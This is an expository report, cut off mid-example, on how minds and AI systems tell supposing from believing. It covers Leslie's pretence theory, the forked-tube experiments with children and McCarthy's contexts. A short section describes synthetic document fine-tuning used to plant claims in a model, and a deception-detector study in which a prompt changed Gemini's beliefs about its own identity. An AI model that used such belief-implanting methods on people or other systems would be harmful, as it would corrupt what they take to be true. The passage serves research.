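# Distinguishing Supposition from Belief in Minds and AI Systems

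## The difference between supposing, believing and pretending

To suppose something is to take it as a premise for a limited purpose without taking it to be true. People do this when they plan, follow a proof or ask what would have happened had they left earlier. To believe something is to represent it as actually true, in a state that by default guides inference and action. A person can suppose and believe the same thing at different times. A driver hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, believes it and heads for the ferry. On another day, when the bridge is open, she plans a winter detour by supposing that it is closed. She works out that the ferry would add forty minutes, then drives across the bridge. To pretend is to act or speak as if something were true while not taking it to be true. The driver does this when her son builds the same bridge out of blocks and she holds up a hand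 in front of his toy cars and announces that it is closed.

The cases differ in the use she makes of the thought. The table adds a fourth, in which she merely imagines the closure.

| She... | What she infers | What she does | What she tells a neighbour who asks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| believes the bridge is closed | The ferry will be busy, and she will be late | Takes the ferry | "It's closed." |
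| supposes it is closed | With the bridge shut, the ferry would add forty minutes | Writes down the detour, then drives across | "It's open." |
| imagines it closed | Whatever detail she cares to fill in: barriers, a tailback, drivers sounding their horns | Usually nothing | "It's open." |
| pretends it is closed | The toy cars have to turn round | Blocks them with a real hand | "It's open." |

Philosophers distinguish belief from similar states, such as imagining, in two main ways, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026). The first appeals to the norm that belief aims at truth, so a false belief has failed in a way that a false imagining has not. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that this norm is neither necessary nor sufficient to distinguish them. The second appeals to function. A man who believes that his trousers are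 on fire will pour water on himself, while a man who only imagines it typically will not. Function is easier to work with when studying a machine, because an experimenter can find out what a state does without first settling what it ought to do.

Pretending that something has happened leads to much the same reasoning as believing it, so inference alone does not distinguish the two. Someone who believes that a full cup has tipped over will conclude that the cup is empty and the table is wet. The psychologist Alan Leslie gave children a pretend tea party with empty cups. When one cup tipped over, they treated it as empty and the others as still full, but they did not expect a wet table. Pretending and supposing differ from believing in what their conclusions may influence once the game or the planning is over.

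Philosophers disagree about whether supposing is a kind of imagining. Some think imagining has richer content, perhaps always including imagery. Others distinguish the two by their effects, since imagining tends to stir emotion and contribute to pretend play, while supposing tends not to. Tamar Szabó Gendler adds that people resist imagining that a moral outrage is right, yet can suppose it for the sake of argument. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft treat supposition as a kind of belief-like imagining that is unconnected to anything like desire. At least some supposing clearly lacks rich content. As The Open University's course text *Imagination* points out, a mathematician can suppose that an abstract formula holds, to see what follows, without imagining it in any normal sense. The dispute does not affect the discussion below, because neither supposing nor imagining something amounts to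 taking a view of the facts. Pretending differs from both because it is something one does. Imagining often guides it, though on some accounts it need not.

### One content, several attitudes

All this assumes that the driver believes, supposes and pretends the same thing. Philosophers call that thing the content and her way of holding it the attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* quotes the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who held that one can affirm, doubt, ask or command a proposition, among other things, without changing which proposition it is. The German logician Gottlob Frege likewise distinguished merely thinking a content from judging it true.

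The best-known argument for the separation comes from the British philosopher Peter Geach. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, called it the Frege point; later writers often speak of the Frege–Geach point. It rests on an ordinary piece of reasoning:

- If the bridge is closed, the ferry is full.
- The bridge is closed.
- Therefore the ferry is full.

In the second line, but not the first, the speaker asserts that the bridge is closed. Someone could truthfully say the first line while the bridge is open. Yet the argument is valid only if "the bridge is closed" means the same in both lines. If asserting were part of the meaning, the words would mean one thing after "if" and another on their own, and this ambiguity would make the argument invalid.

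Geach used this against theories that build an act into the meaning of a word. On one such theory, calling a deed bad is condemning it, not describing it. In Geach's example, a father reasons that if doing a thing is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad; that tormenting the cat is bad; and that getting your little brother to torment the cat is therefore bad. The father condemns nothing in the first premise, but "bad" must have the same meaning there as in the other lines for the argument to be valid. A theory that equates the word's meaning with an act of condemnation does not explain how the meaning could stay the same.

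Geach also noticed that little in ordinary language shows whether a speaker is asserting something. The phrase "it is true that" doesn't show this, since it can follow an "if". Apart from a few special constructions, English only has ways of cancelling assertion, and a hearer can miss them. Someone who doesn't hear the "if" at the start of a conditional may take the rest for a claim, and the speaker then has to explain, like Alice, "I only said 'if'". A mind or machine can make a similar mistake internally by treating something it has only supposed as actual. This report uses the term *status mark* for whatever in a system makes its other processes treat a content as supposed rather than actual, such as a tag or a separate store.

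Geach left open how assent works in thought, as opposed to speech. He mentioned Spinoza's idea that a thought carries assent unless it occurs as part of a larger thought. On this view, a boy who is thinking only of a winged horse, and knows nothing that rules one out, cannot help assenting to its existence. Geach thought the idea was neat and compatible with the Frege point, though he would have dropped it if the two had conflicted. A symposium at the Collège de France (2021) presented it as a rival to the usual reading of Frege, on which contents have no force of their own and judgement adds it from outside. The two views predict different results when a status mark fails. If assent is the default, a supposition that loses its mark becomes a belief, whereas if contents start out neutral, it may just have no effect.

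Other critics reject Geach's lesson more directly. They hold that a speaker can put forward an act that has force without committing herself to it, so her lack of commitment does not show that her words lack force. Even on this view, someone who says "if the bridge is closed" has not committed herself to the claim that it is closed, which is enough to distinguish supposing from believing.

### Two senses of "factive"

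Linguists already use "non-factive" in a different sense from the one that would naturally describe supposition. *Fact* (Kiparsky and Kiparsky, 1970) divided verbs and adjectives by what a speaker takes for granted in using them. "I regret that it is raining" presupposes that it is raining, while "I suppose that it is raining" does not. The presupposition survives negation, so "Sam doesn't know that it is raining" still conveys that it is raining, whereas "Sam doesn't think that it is raining" does not. Philosophers and logicians often use a slightly different definition, on which a verb is factive if a sentence using it entails the clause that follows. For example, nobody knows that the bridge is closed unless it is. By either definition "know" is factive and "believe" is not, because people believe falsehoods.

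The linguistic boundary is less clear than this suggests. In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser ran six experiments on twenty verbs and similar expressions, testing whether the embedded clause follows from the sentence and whether speakers remain committed to it in other constructions. The supposedly factive expressions varied more than linguists had assumed, and the results gave little support to a sharp division between factive and nonfactive ones. Geach had already doubted that "know" always carries this commitment. Someone who said in 1916 "If Russell knows that Wittgenstein is dead, then Wittgenstein is dead" would not have been asserting that Wittgenstein was dead.

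The linguists' sense of "non-factive" does not separate supposing from believing, since Kiparsky and Kiparsky list both "believe" and "suppose" as non-factive. Their classification concerns the speaker who reports a state. A neighbour who says that the driver believes the bridge is closed leaves open whether it is, even though the driver's belief commits her to the closure. From here on, "non-factive" describes a state that does not commit the system in it to the truth of the content. Supposing, imagining and pretending are non-factive in this sense, but believing is not, even when the belief is false. A driver who wrongly believes the bridge is closed because she misheard the radio still queues for the ferry. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan has a similar feature in mind when he calls imagining "epistemically safe".

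### Carry-over and intrusion

Supposition uses the same contents as belief and much the same inferences, so each can interfere with the other. *Carry-over* is the error of treating supposed content as actual outside the supposition. The driver who planned her detour on Monday makes this error if she warns a colleague on Tuesday that the bridge is closed. *Intrusion* is the error of letting actual knowledge override the supposed content within the supposition. A man makes this error if, asked to suppose the bridge closed and name the fastest way to the hospital, he answers "over the bridge, ten minutes". His mistake is to use the one fact that the supposition set aside. Other actual knowledge can still be used, since nobody could plan the detour without the ferry timetable.

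Gendler makes a related distinction between imaginative *quarantining* and *contagion*. Quarantining is the normal condition, in which imagined events have effects only within the imagined scenario, so a person who has imagined winning the lottery does not expect to find a million dollars in her account. In contagion, imagined content directly influences real attitudes or behaviour, as when someone who has pictured a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door. Contagion is broader than carry-over, since the hesitation may be leftover fear and the same person would say, if asked, that the closet is empty.

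Carry-over can also happen through memory. Some weeks after her planning, the driver may remember a closure but not whether she read about it or imagined it. Psychologists call the ability to tell whether an experience or a memory came from the world or from one's own imagination *reality monitoring*. *Input decoupling* means that a representation is active or usable without being caused by what the system currently perceives or receives. The driver's thought about the bridge while she is still at breakfast is decoupled, whether she believes the bridge is closed or only supposes it.

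### What "belief" means for a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one short piece at a time. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. They store what the model has learned from its training text and ordinarily stay fixed while the model is in use. The *prompt* is the text that a user or developer supplies. The *context* is all the text the model can draw on at a given moment: the prompt, the earlier conversation, any documents or search results, and what the model has written so far. As the model processes a context, it computes *activations*, which are intermediate numbers that change with every input. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights. In *synthetic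 document fine-tuning*, developers generate many documents that all treat a chosen claim as true and train the model on them, hoping it will absorb the claim.

A false claim can therefore reach a model in two ways. If a user types "suppose the bridge is closed", the claim is in the context next to the word "suppose", and a new conversation starts without it unless a memory feature carries it over. If a developer fine-tunes the model on a thousand invented news reports of the closure, any trace they leave is in the weights and can affect every later conversation.

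Whether such a system believes anything depends on what "belief" means. On a representational view, a believer needs an internal structure that corresponds to the proposition, such as a sentence in a language of thought. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a more permissive definition, drawn from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. The paper suggests that an explicit internal representation is perhaps enough for belief but not required. Below, "belief" has this functional sense when applied to AI systems and implies nothing about experience or understanding. A system's *actual model* is the information it relies on by default when it answers questions about the world or acts in it.

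Even in this modest sense, beliefs are harder to identify in a language model than in an animal. We can infer what a dog believes from what it does because we can guess what it wants, but it is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. If a model only converses, an observer also has little evidence besides its words, so the table's column for what the driver does would be nearly empty for that model. A language model's beliefs also shift with context far more readily than a person's do.

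An experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how a model's later answers can help distinguish pretence from belief. They used prompts from MASK, a test of model honesty, that cast the model in dramatic roles, such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. When they then told Google's Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini, as one would expect if it had been pretending. They also gave Gemini a prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was then very hard to get Gemini to stop identifying as Qwen without strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat a model's training). Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests that it wasn't simply obeying the prompt. Smith and colleagues concluded that the plain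 statement had probably changed what the model believed about itself. The inference is reasonable, though a model's own name may be unusually easy to change, since developers often supply one in the prompt.

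## Why thinking about what is absent is not yet supposing

The driver at breakfast can think about the unseen bridge whether she believes it is closed or only supposes it, so something else must distinguish belief from supposition. Researchers often call this difference "decoupling", a word they also use for two other properties.

### Three properties with one name

One of the three is input decoupling, or independence from current input. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that pretending depends on this ability. As Leslie (1987) summarises his view in *Pretense and Representation*, a child can pretend only once she can represent absent objects and situations, which she begins to do in her second year.

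Thinking about what is absent can also be independent of immediate action. The driver can go through the detour turn by turn without getting up from the table. Tecwyn et al. (2012), writing about orangutans, use "mental simulation" for working through possible actions and their outcomes before acting. Other researchers call slightly different versions of this "abstract problem representation" or "secondary representation".

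Leslie used "decoupling" to mean isolation from belief, in which a system can use a content without adding it to what it takes to be true. He wrote that pretending decouples a representation from its "normal input-output relations". When a child pretends that a banana is a telephone, she suspends the usual step from thinking "this is a telephone" to believing that she is holding one. The representation is not cut off from her senses and muscles, as Leslie's phrase might suggest, because she is still looking at the banana and lifting it to her ear.

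A thought can be independent of immediate action without being isolated from belief. Most of a person's beliefs have no effect on what she is doing at any given moment. Her belief that the ferry runs on Sundays may not affect anything she does until Sunday, but she holds it all week. A thought can also be independent of input without being isolated from belief, as the table shows.

| | Taken as actual | Not taken as actual |
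|---|---|---|
| Driven by current input | Seeing that the barrier is down; mistaking a mark on the table for a spider | Seeing a stick look bent in water while knowing it is straight; using the banana in one's hand as a telephone |
| Not driven by current input | Believing, while in Leeds, that Lima is on the Pacific coast; dreaming of a missed train | Supposing at breakfast that the bridge is closed |

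The bottom left cell contains thoughts that are independent of input but are still not suppositions. Nothing around the woman in Leeds shows where Lima is, yet she is right to take her thought as actual. Memory would be of little use if people believed only what was in front of them. The dreamer is wrong to take her thought as actual, since she is lying in a quiet room, but she usually does not doubt the train until she wakes up. Hers is the less certain example, because some philosophers think that dreamers only imagine what they dream, and in a lucid dream the sleeper knows she is dreaming.

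In the top right cell, current input produces a content that the person does not believe. The stick still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The banana belongs here too, although no telephone is in view, because the child's thought is about the thing in her hand, whose shape probably helped to prompt it. A system that could represent absent things would therefore have something needed for memory and foresight, but it might still be unable to suppose anything.

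### Leslie's argument from the banana

Leslie wanted to know why pretending does not distort what a young child knows. He started from what he called primary representations, whose function is to represent the world accurately and literally. They include what the child perceives and the general knowledge she builds from it, such as what bananas are and what people do with telephones. He argued that she cannot be using only these when she pretends.

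Pretending differs from making a mistake. A man who jumps up because he mistakenly thinks he sees a spider on the table acts as if a spider were there, but he is not pretending. A pretender perceives the situation correctly while pretending. The child with the banana therefore needs two representations at once, one of it as a banana and one as a telephone. Both must be about the same object, since this banana serves as the telephone.

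Leslie then supposed that both were primary, and worked out what would happen to a child who pretends that a shell is a cup. Suppose her mental symbol CUP gets its meaning from a link to the way cups look, and pretending links it to the look of the shell too. If the new link has the same standing as the old one, CUP now means shells as well as cups. Each new game adds another link and makes her symbols less useful. She also can't repeat the game, because once a shell really is a cup for her, she can no longer pretend that it is one. Similarly, pretending that a banana is a telephone would stretch her idea of a telephone to cover bananas and give bananas the properties of telephones. Leslie called this problem *representational abuse*.

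The damage would also affect her inferences. If a child pretended that an empty cup contained water, her knowledge would include an empty cup with water in it. She could then no longer infer that a cup contains nothing because it is empty. Imaginary objects are a further problem, because the scene contains nothing for the symbol to link to.

Watching other people pretend would cause similar trouble. A child learns what telephones are partly by seeing people talk into them. If she took everything she saw literally, she would watch her mother talk into a banana and, as Leslie put it, "end up with some funny ideas about either bananas or mother or both".

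Children start to pretend at roughly 18 to 24 months, and they join in when others pretend, without ending up in this state. A toddler who pushes a toy car along the floor and makes engine noises may only be doing what she has learned people do with that object. Leslie therefore counted play as pretense only if the child made one object stand in for another, gave something a property it lacked or invented an object that wasn't there. Since children do these things and keep their knowledge intact, he concluded that they must quarantine pretend representations from primary ones, and he proposed a format that works rather like quotation marks.

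Leslie's argument works only if a pretend link would have the same standing as a real one and would last. A child might instead drop the link when the game ends, or learn so slowly that a few minutes with a banana hardly change what she knows. Either would protect her long-term knowledge, but neither would help during the game, when she has to treat the object as a telephone and still know that it is a banana. And if she drops a link because it came from a game, she is already treating it differently from one that came from a real telephone. The argument is therefore good evidence that children separate the contents somehow, but much weaker evidence for a particular mechanism. Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, offer a rival account that keeps the separation without Leslie's format.

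### Guesses that the guesser takes for facts

Some minds may be able to imagine something that has not happened yet without being able to treat it as merely possible. Leahy and Carey argue in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020) that this is true of children until about age four. On their account, when a ball is about to drop into a tube with two exits, a three-year-old simulates one outcome, such as the ball coming out on the left, and adds it to her model of the actual world, so she takes it as settled where the ball will come out.

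Leahy and Carey call this a *minimal representation of possibility*. An onlooker can see that the outcome is only possible, but nothing in the child's mind marks it as such. An older child forms a *modal representation*, in which she represents both outcomes and marks each as something she can neither rule out nor accept yet.

A creature with only minimal representations would often do well. Leahy and Carey describe a young chimpanzee searching for its mother. The chimpanzee can guess where she is, go there, and guess again if she isn't there, without keeping several possible places in mind. A wrong guess need not surprise it more than any other false belief would. Being limited to one guess at a time matters when the creature has to consider alternatives together. Someone who has forgotten whether a friend wanted milk or cream can bring both, but a mind that settles on one guess would not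 think of doing so.

In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published an experiment that gave young children a problem of this sort. Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare*. An experimenter dropped a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y and secretly controlled which exit it came out of. Children aged two to four first watched the ball fall, then had twelve chances to catch it. If they missed, it rolled away down a ramp. Nobody told or showed them that they could put a hand under each exit.

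Most four-year-olds covered both exits from the first trial onwards. All the two-year-olds and many three-year-olds covered only one exit on the first trial, and many of those who later covered both went back to covering one. Great apes behaved much like the two-year-olds, even over as many as 96 trials. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) used the 2016 success rates, 38% for three-year-olds and 80% for four-year-olds, to set the sample sizes in *Three-year-olds' ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities*. According to Leahy and Carey, a child who covers one exit is simply putting her hand where she thinks the ball will go.

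A game with three cups tests their proposal more exactly. An experimenter hides one sticker in one of two cups, without letting the child see which, and another sticker in a third cup. The child may pick one cup. Adults always take the third, which is certain to hold a sticker, while someone picking at random would take it a third of the time. Children under four take it about half the time, as do chimpanzees playing for food. We would expect this if the child guesses which of the first two cups holds the sticker and treats her guess as knowledge. She would then think she knows of two cups with stickers and have no reason to prefer either.

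Children also seem to mistake guesses for knowledge when they talk. If an experimenter shows them a toy lion and a toy tiger, hides one in a box and asks whether they know what is inside, most three- to five-year-olds say that they do and name an animal. Yet even three-year-olds admit ignorance when they have had no hint. The experimenter already knows the answer, so the child may think he wants a guess. When a newcomer wanted to know what was inside, more four-year-olds admitted that they did not know, but three-year-olds did not improve.

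### What the forked tube measures

The age difference on the forked tube has been easy to reproduce. Leahy and Carey's *Modal concepts* reports a replication. When Turan-Küçük and Kibbe repeated the task, 6 of 24 three-year-olds and 19 of 24 four-year-olds covered both exits on the first trial. Researchers disagree about why the younger children fail.

Redshaw and colleagues tested three explanations that don't involve uncertainty: young children might be unable to coordinate two hands, might be unable to prepare for two outcomes of any kind, or might use one hand for each ball they had seen. They gave 32 children aged about two and a half both the forked tube and a pair of separate tubes. Both tasks require a hand under each exit, but the experimenter dropped two balls at once into the separate tubes, so both outcomes were certain. Of the 16 children who started with the forked tube, ten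 never covered both exits and two always did. When the same children moved to the separate tubes, twelve always covered both and two never did. The number of balls in the demonstration had no detectable effect. Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) found a similar contrast between certain and uncertain outcomes in three-year-olds.

The other 16 children fit the explanation less well. They started with the double tube and, trial by trial, did about as well on the forked tube afterwards. All of them covered both exits at least once. They were less consistent on the forked tube, though, where nine lapsed into covering only one exit, compared with one on the double tube. Redshaw and colleagues think the double tube had conditioned them to use two hands and that the habit carried over weakly. But the children might also have learned, through practice, a plan they had not thought of.

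Turan-Küçük and Kibbe tested this second idea, that three-year-olds understand the ball could come out of either exit but do not think of the right action. They showed 50 children videos of two women playing the game. Suzy put a hand under each exit, while Jane put both hands under one, and both caught the marble every time. When the experimenter asked who would catch it "for sure", 20 of 24 three-year-olds chose Suzy, as did 23 of 26 four-year-olds. Other children watched the videos and then tried to catch the marble themselves. Among them, 17 of 24 three-year-olds covered both exits on the first trial, nearly three times as many as without the videos.

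These results do not show that the three-year-olds had two outcomes in mind. Reviewers pointed out that a child with a single guess might favour Suzy because she always covers the exit the child is thinking of, and that a child might copy her without seeing the point. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe therefore ran another experiment in which the videos of Suzy and Jane showed only where they put their hands, with no marble. Again, 20 of 24 three-year-olds chose Suzy. The children then had to catch a marble from one of two parallel tubes, where they could see which exit it would come out of. All but one of the three-year-olds covered only that exit, so they were not simply imitating Suzy.

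The original task therefore probably underestimates three-year-olds, but this does not quite refute Leahy and Carey. A child could simulate a single drop when she hears the question. Suzy would catch the marble whichever exit the child imagined, but Jane might not. The parallel tubes may also look too different from the forked one to prompt imitation. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe do not claim that every three-year-old has an adult concept of possibility.

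Another experiment raises a difficulty for the rival account. Children had one container to catch a marble from either a straight slide or a forked one. Four-year-olds did about as well as three-year-olds, and both groups sometimes chose a branch of the forked slide. If four-year-olds do better on the tube because they can now represent alternatives, the same ability should help them with the slides.

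Seed and Dickerson suggest in *Future thinking* that two-year-olds and apes may not understand how objects move through tubes. Young children and chimpanzees have expected food dropped into a slanted or S-shaped tube to fall straight down. The double tube does not rule this out, because its pipes are straight. But participants in the 2016 experiment did not put their hands directly below the opening, and they had already watched balls come out on both sides.

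Seed and Dickerson also cite an experiment in which a toy mouse could go down either side of a forked slide. Only a minority of three- to five-year-olds put mats under both sides to protect it, but the children could say where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way. A child's failure to prepare for an alternative is therefore poor evidence that she cannot represent it.

Attempts to make such tasks easier have had mixed results. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, replicated a finding that children between two and a half and three do as well on a modified four-container game as five-year-olds had done on earlier versions. This success did not extend to the simpler three-container game when the researchers modified it in the same way.

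The animal evidence is open to similar dispute. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe cite a study in which chimpanzees competing with a human for food behaved as if preparing for both outcomes. A reply to that study, *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, points out that five of fourteen primates in earlier tube experiments had covered both exits without having seen it done. They were therefore physically able to do it, but all five later went back to covering one exit.

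Leahy and Carey's description is coherent even if three-year-olds turn out not to fit it. A creature could predict events it has not perceived, revise its predictions when they fail, and treat each one as fact in the meantime. Its predictions would be independent of current input but not isolated from belief.

The same creature might still be able to pretend. Leahy and Carey grant that toddlers can keep a model of a pretend world alongside their model of the real one. Leahy and Carey think this is easier because the two models don't compete, whereas the two exits of the tube are competing answers to one question about the real world. If they are right, children can isolate what they know to be false well before they can isolate what might turn out to be true. Supposing covers both, so it may not develop as a single ability.

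### Different treatment, with or without a label

To suppose something, a system must do more than represent it in its absence. Its other processes must also treat the content, and any conclusions drawn from it, differently from beliefs. If the driver supposes that the bridge is closed and works out that the ferry will be full, she should not ring a friend to warn him.

The isolation has to be selective. When a child pretends a banana is a telephone, the pretence must draw on what she knows about telephones and lead her to lift the banana to her ear. But it must not affect which object she fetches when her mother needs to make a call.

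Having low confidence in something is different from supposing it. A driver who thinks the bridge is probably closed has some reason to take the ferry today, while one who only supposes it is closed has none. Leahy and Carey describe animals and young children that seek more information or skip a hard trial when they are unsure, perhaps because they respond to cues such as their own hesitation. Such cues can make a creature more cautious about acting on a thought without making that thought a supposition.

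A system can suppose something without storing a sentence such as "this is not real". Leahy and Carey require a symbol that marks something as merely possible, but in their diagram of picture-like representations the symbol is just a grey tint. Nor would a sentence be enough on its own. A system could store "the bridge is closed" next to "that was only a supposition" and still head for the ferry, if the process that chooses its route used only the first. The system would also have to treat the second sentence as true rather than supposed, and adding a third sentence to say so would raise the same problem. A system could instead keep its suppositions in a temporary store that only its planner uses, and clear the store when the planning is over. It would need no label, because the process that chooses today's route would never have access to the supposed closure.

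## How a system can mark a content as not actual

A system can keep a supposition apart from its beliefs by holding it in a temporary store, writing the difference into the thought itself, or attaching a tag that limits which processes may use it. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed each of these designs for the human mind, and computer scientists have worked out explicit versions. The designs differ in what they store, how much work they create for the rest of the system, and how they fail.

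### A separate store

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich add a *Possible World Box* to a common picture of the mind, which has beliefs in a Belief Box and desires in a Desire Box. The new box is a separate workspace where the mind builds a description of how things would be if some assumption held. Each box represents a group of states that share causes and effects that other states lack, not a place in the brain. The thought that the bridge is closed can occur in the Belief Box or the Possible World Box, in the same mental code, but it is a belief only in the Belief Box.

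When the driver plans her detour, the bridge closure goes into the Possible World Box as a premise. Little follows from it alone, so the system adds everything she already believes, such as where her office is and when the ferry sails. This creates a contradiction, because she believes that the bridge is open. Nichols and Stich propose that a mechanism they call the UpDater removes such conflicts. The mind already needs this mechanism to revise beliefs in response to news, as when Stich walked into his doctor's office, heard that President Kennedy had been killed, and had to change a large number of beliefs at once. In the Possible World Box, the UpDater treats the premise like such news and alters or deletes whatever conflicts with it.

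The mind's ordinary inference mechanism then works out what follows. Nichols and Stich asked college students to act out a visit to a fast-food restaurant. One "cashier" charged $4.85, took $20 in play money and gave back $15.15, so the student's arithmetic worked the same way in the game as outside it. Another mechanism, the Script Elaborator, fills in details that no inference supplies, such as what the customer orders.

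Inference and updating work on both boxes, but decision-making uses only beliefs and desires, so merely supposing that the bridge is closed cannot make the driver head for the ferry. Planning would be pointless if no results of supposition carried over into belief. In this model they carry over as conditional beliefs, such as the belief that if the bridge were closed, the ferry would be full. People also form accurate beliefs about what they pretended. In an experiment by Alison Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter, which Nichols and Stich describe, three- and four-year-olds easily recalled what they had pretended earlier, though most of the three-year-olds could not report their own earlier false beliefs.

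The main difficulty in supposing something is deciding what else to change. If the bridge is closed, the ferry will be busier but the river will be just as wide, and nobody has explained how a mind sorts the affected beliefs from the rest so quickly. Researchers call this the frame problem. Nichols and Stich reply that people face it whenever they learn something new, so supposing adds no new kind of difficulty. It does add work, though, because a driver who compares five possible closures needs five revisions and must keep all of them from altering what she believes.

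Intrusion occurs when the UpDater misses a belief that depends on the bridge being open, and carry-over occurs when a conclusion enters the Belief Box without its "if". A single workspace also has trouble with two suppositions at once. To compare a closed bridge with a cancelled ferry, the driver needs a second box or a way to tell the entries in the first apart.

Sinhababu, in *Imagination and Belief*, doubts that beliefs combine so freely with what one imagines. He can imagine that he is Spider-Man while believing that Spider-Man does not exist, without concluding that he doesn't exist. Nichols and Stich could answer that the UpDater has removed the belief about Spider-Man. Sinhababu thinks that people fill in an imagined scene with believed details only where the rules of that imagining allow it. Both answers require a filter on beliefs, and Nichols and Stich's model includes little detail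 about how that filter works.

### An operator inside the content

In Leslie's account, a supposition differs from a belief in the representation itself, which is placed in quotation marks. He called the mechanism that does this the decoupler and described three parts. The first copies an ordinary representation, such as "this cup is empty", into quotation marks, while the original continues to function as usual. The second uses general knowledge to change the copy to "this empty cup contains tea". The third links the copy to the real cup on the table.

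The child needs no special rules for reasoning about pretend tea. In Leslie's account, quotation marks around a thought mark it as pretence, and a conclusion drawn from a thought in quotation marks is in quotation marks too. The child knows that upturned cups spill, so she infers "the table is wet" from "the cup contains tea", and both thoughts are marked as pretence. If the cup really contains tea, neither thought is marked and she can expect a wet table.

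Leslie also added a part that records who takes what attitude. *Pretending and believing* (Leslie, 1994) lists four parts of the full format: an agent, an attitude, a real object or situation, and a description. A child who watches her mother talk into a banana represents that Mother PRETENDS, of the banana, that "it is a telephone". If BELIEVES replaces PRETENDS, the same format represents a mother who mistakes the banana for a telephone. Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, point out that on Leslie's theory the child stores the whole structure in her Belief Box. She believes, correctly, that her mother is pretending, and the quotation marks keep her from believing that the banana is a telephone.

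Nichols and Stich accept the marks in Leslie's theory. They argue that a special marker that changes how the mind treats a thought amounts to a separate box, so this half of the theory differs from theirs only in notation. But they see no reason why a child must have the concept of pretending in order to pretend. Stich and Tarzia compare pretending to the behavior of a crow that bends a wire to pull food out of a pipe. The crow presumably wants the food, but that is no evidence that it has a concept of wanting.

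Leslie's best reply is that children begin to pretend alone and to understand other people's pretence at about the same age, which makes sense if both depend on one format. Nichols and Stich suggested that a child could join in just by noticing that her mother is behaving in a way that would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone. Friedman and Leslie (2007) objected that this rule would count some ordinary behaviour as pretence and miss some real pretence. Stich and Tarzia found the objection persuasive and replaced the rule, but they still deny that an innate PRETEND concept explains how a child recognises pretence or knows what to do.

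Evidence from autism does not show which theory is right. Autistic children tend to have difficulty both with pretend play and with tasks about other people's false beliefs, and Leslie took this as support for his format. Nichols and Stich reply that, on either theory, if both abilities depend on a mechanism that keeps some contents separate from beliefs, damage to that mechanism would impair both.

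Leslie first called his format *metarepresentation*. The psychologist Josef Perner objected that the word means representing something *as* a representation, as a child does when she understands that a photograph or a belief can misrepresent things. On his account, a toddler needs only multiple models to pretend, one of the current situation and others of past or imagined ones. Leslie answered that models leave out the agent. An outdated photograph is not a mistake until someone takes it to show how things are now. Associating a person with a model is not enough either, since people associate can-openers with kitchens without thinking that can-openers believe anything. This is a strong reply about understanding other people, but someone planning her own detour need not think about any agent, and for that purpose Perner's models are close to separate stores.

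The operator format can hold many contents at once and nest them, as in "Mother pretends that Father thinks it is raining", but every inference rule has to preserve the marks. If a single step drops them, "the table is wet" becomes a belief even though "the cup contains tea" is still quoted. The marks also have to last in memory. Leslie describes a child who resumes an old game by recalling "teddy is ill" with its quotation marks. Without them, she would remember the illness as real.

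### A tag that limits use

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in a chapter of *Metarepresentations* (2000), treat supposition as one case of a wider problem, which is that much useful information holds only within limits. Berries may be ripe only in one valley in August, or the claim that a path is safe may come from a cousin who exaggerates. A mind that applied such information everywhere would make constant errors, but if it refused to store it, it would lose most of what it could learn.

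Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind stores information of this kind with a *scope*, which records things like its source, time and place and restricts what it may combine with. On their account, a system treats something as true when it lets the content combine freely with everything else it knows. A supposed closure would be restricted. The driver could still combine it with the ferry timetable, but any conclusions would carry the same restriction. Leslie's agent and attitude are then two of the many things a scope can record.

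The mind can also change a tag. If the cousin's claim about the path turns out to be right, the mind can drop the restriction and use the claim as general knowledge. With a separate store, it would have to move the claim, and with the operator format, it would have to take the claim out of quotation marks.

Processes now have to check the scope of two pieces of information before combining them, and work out the scope of the result. If a tag is lost, the system treats a local or supposed claim as general knowledge. If a tag is too strict, the system can't use the claim where it is needed. For example, the driver cannot plan for a closure if she may not combine it with the timetable.

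### Contexts and assumption sets in AI

Computer programs need explicit rules for marking a content as not actual. In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), John McCarthy wrote *ist(c, p)* to state that proposition *p* is true in context *c*. For example, a program can store that Holmes is a detective in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories without concluding that London had such a detective. It can also enter that context, reason with the plain statement "Holmes is a detective", and label its conclusions with the context when it leaves.

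*Lifting rules* specify what can be transferred from one context to another. The driver's plan could be a context in which the bridge is closed. One rule would bring in the ferry timetable from her model of the actual world, but no rule would bring in her belief that the bridge is open. Someone has to write these rules, so the frame problem returns as a programming task. Rules that are too permissive cause intrusion by letting too much into the plan, or carry-over by letting too much out.

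Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a system that tracks suppositions through their consequences. A truth maintenance system (TMS) records why a program holds each conclusion, so that the conclusion can be withdrawn when the reasons fail. Earlier systems typically worked with one consistent set of beliefs and had to revise it before exploring an alternative. De Kleer's system stores each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would be enough to support it, which lets a program explore many alternatives side by side.

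Suppose the driver's planner has three assumptions:

- A: the bridge is closed.
- B: there is a football match today.
- C: she drives to work across the bridge.

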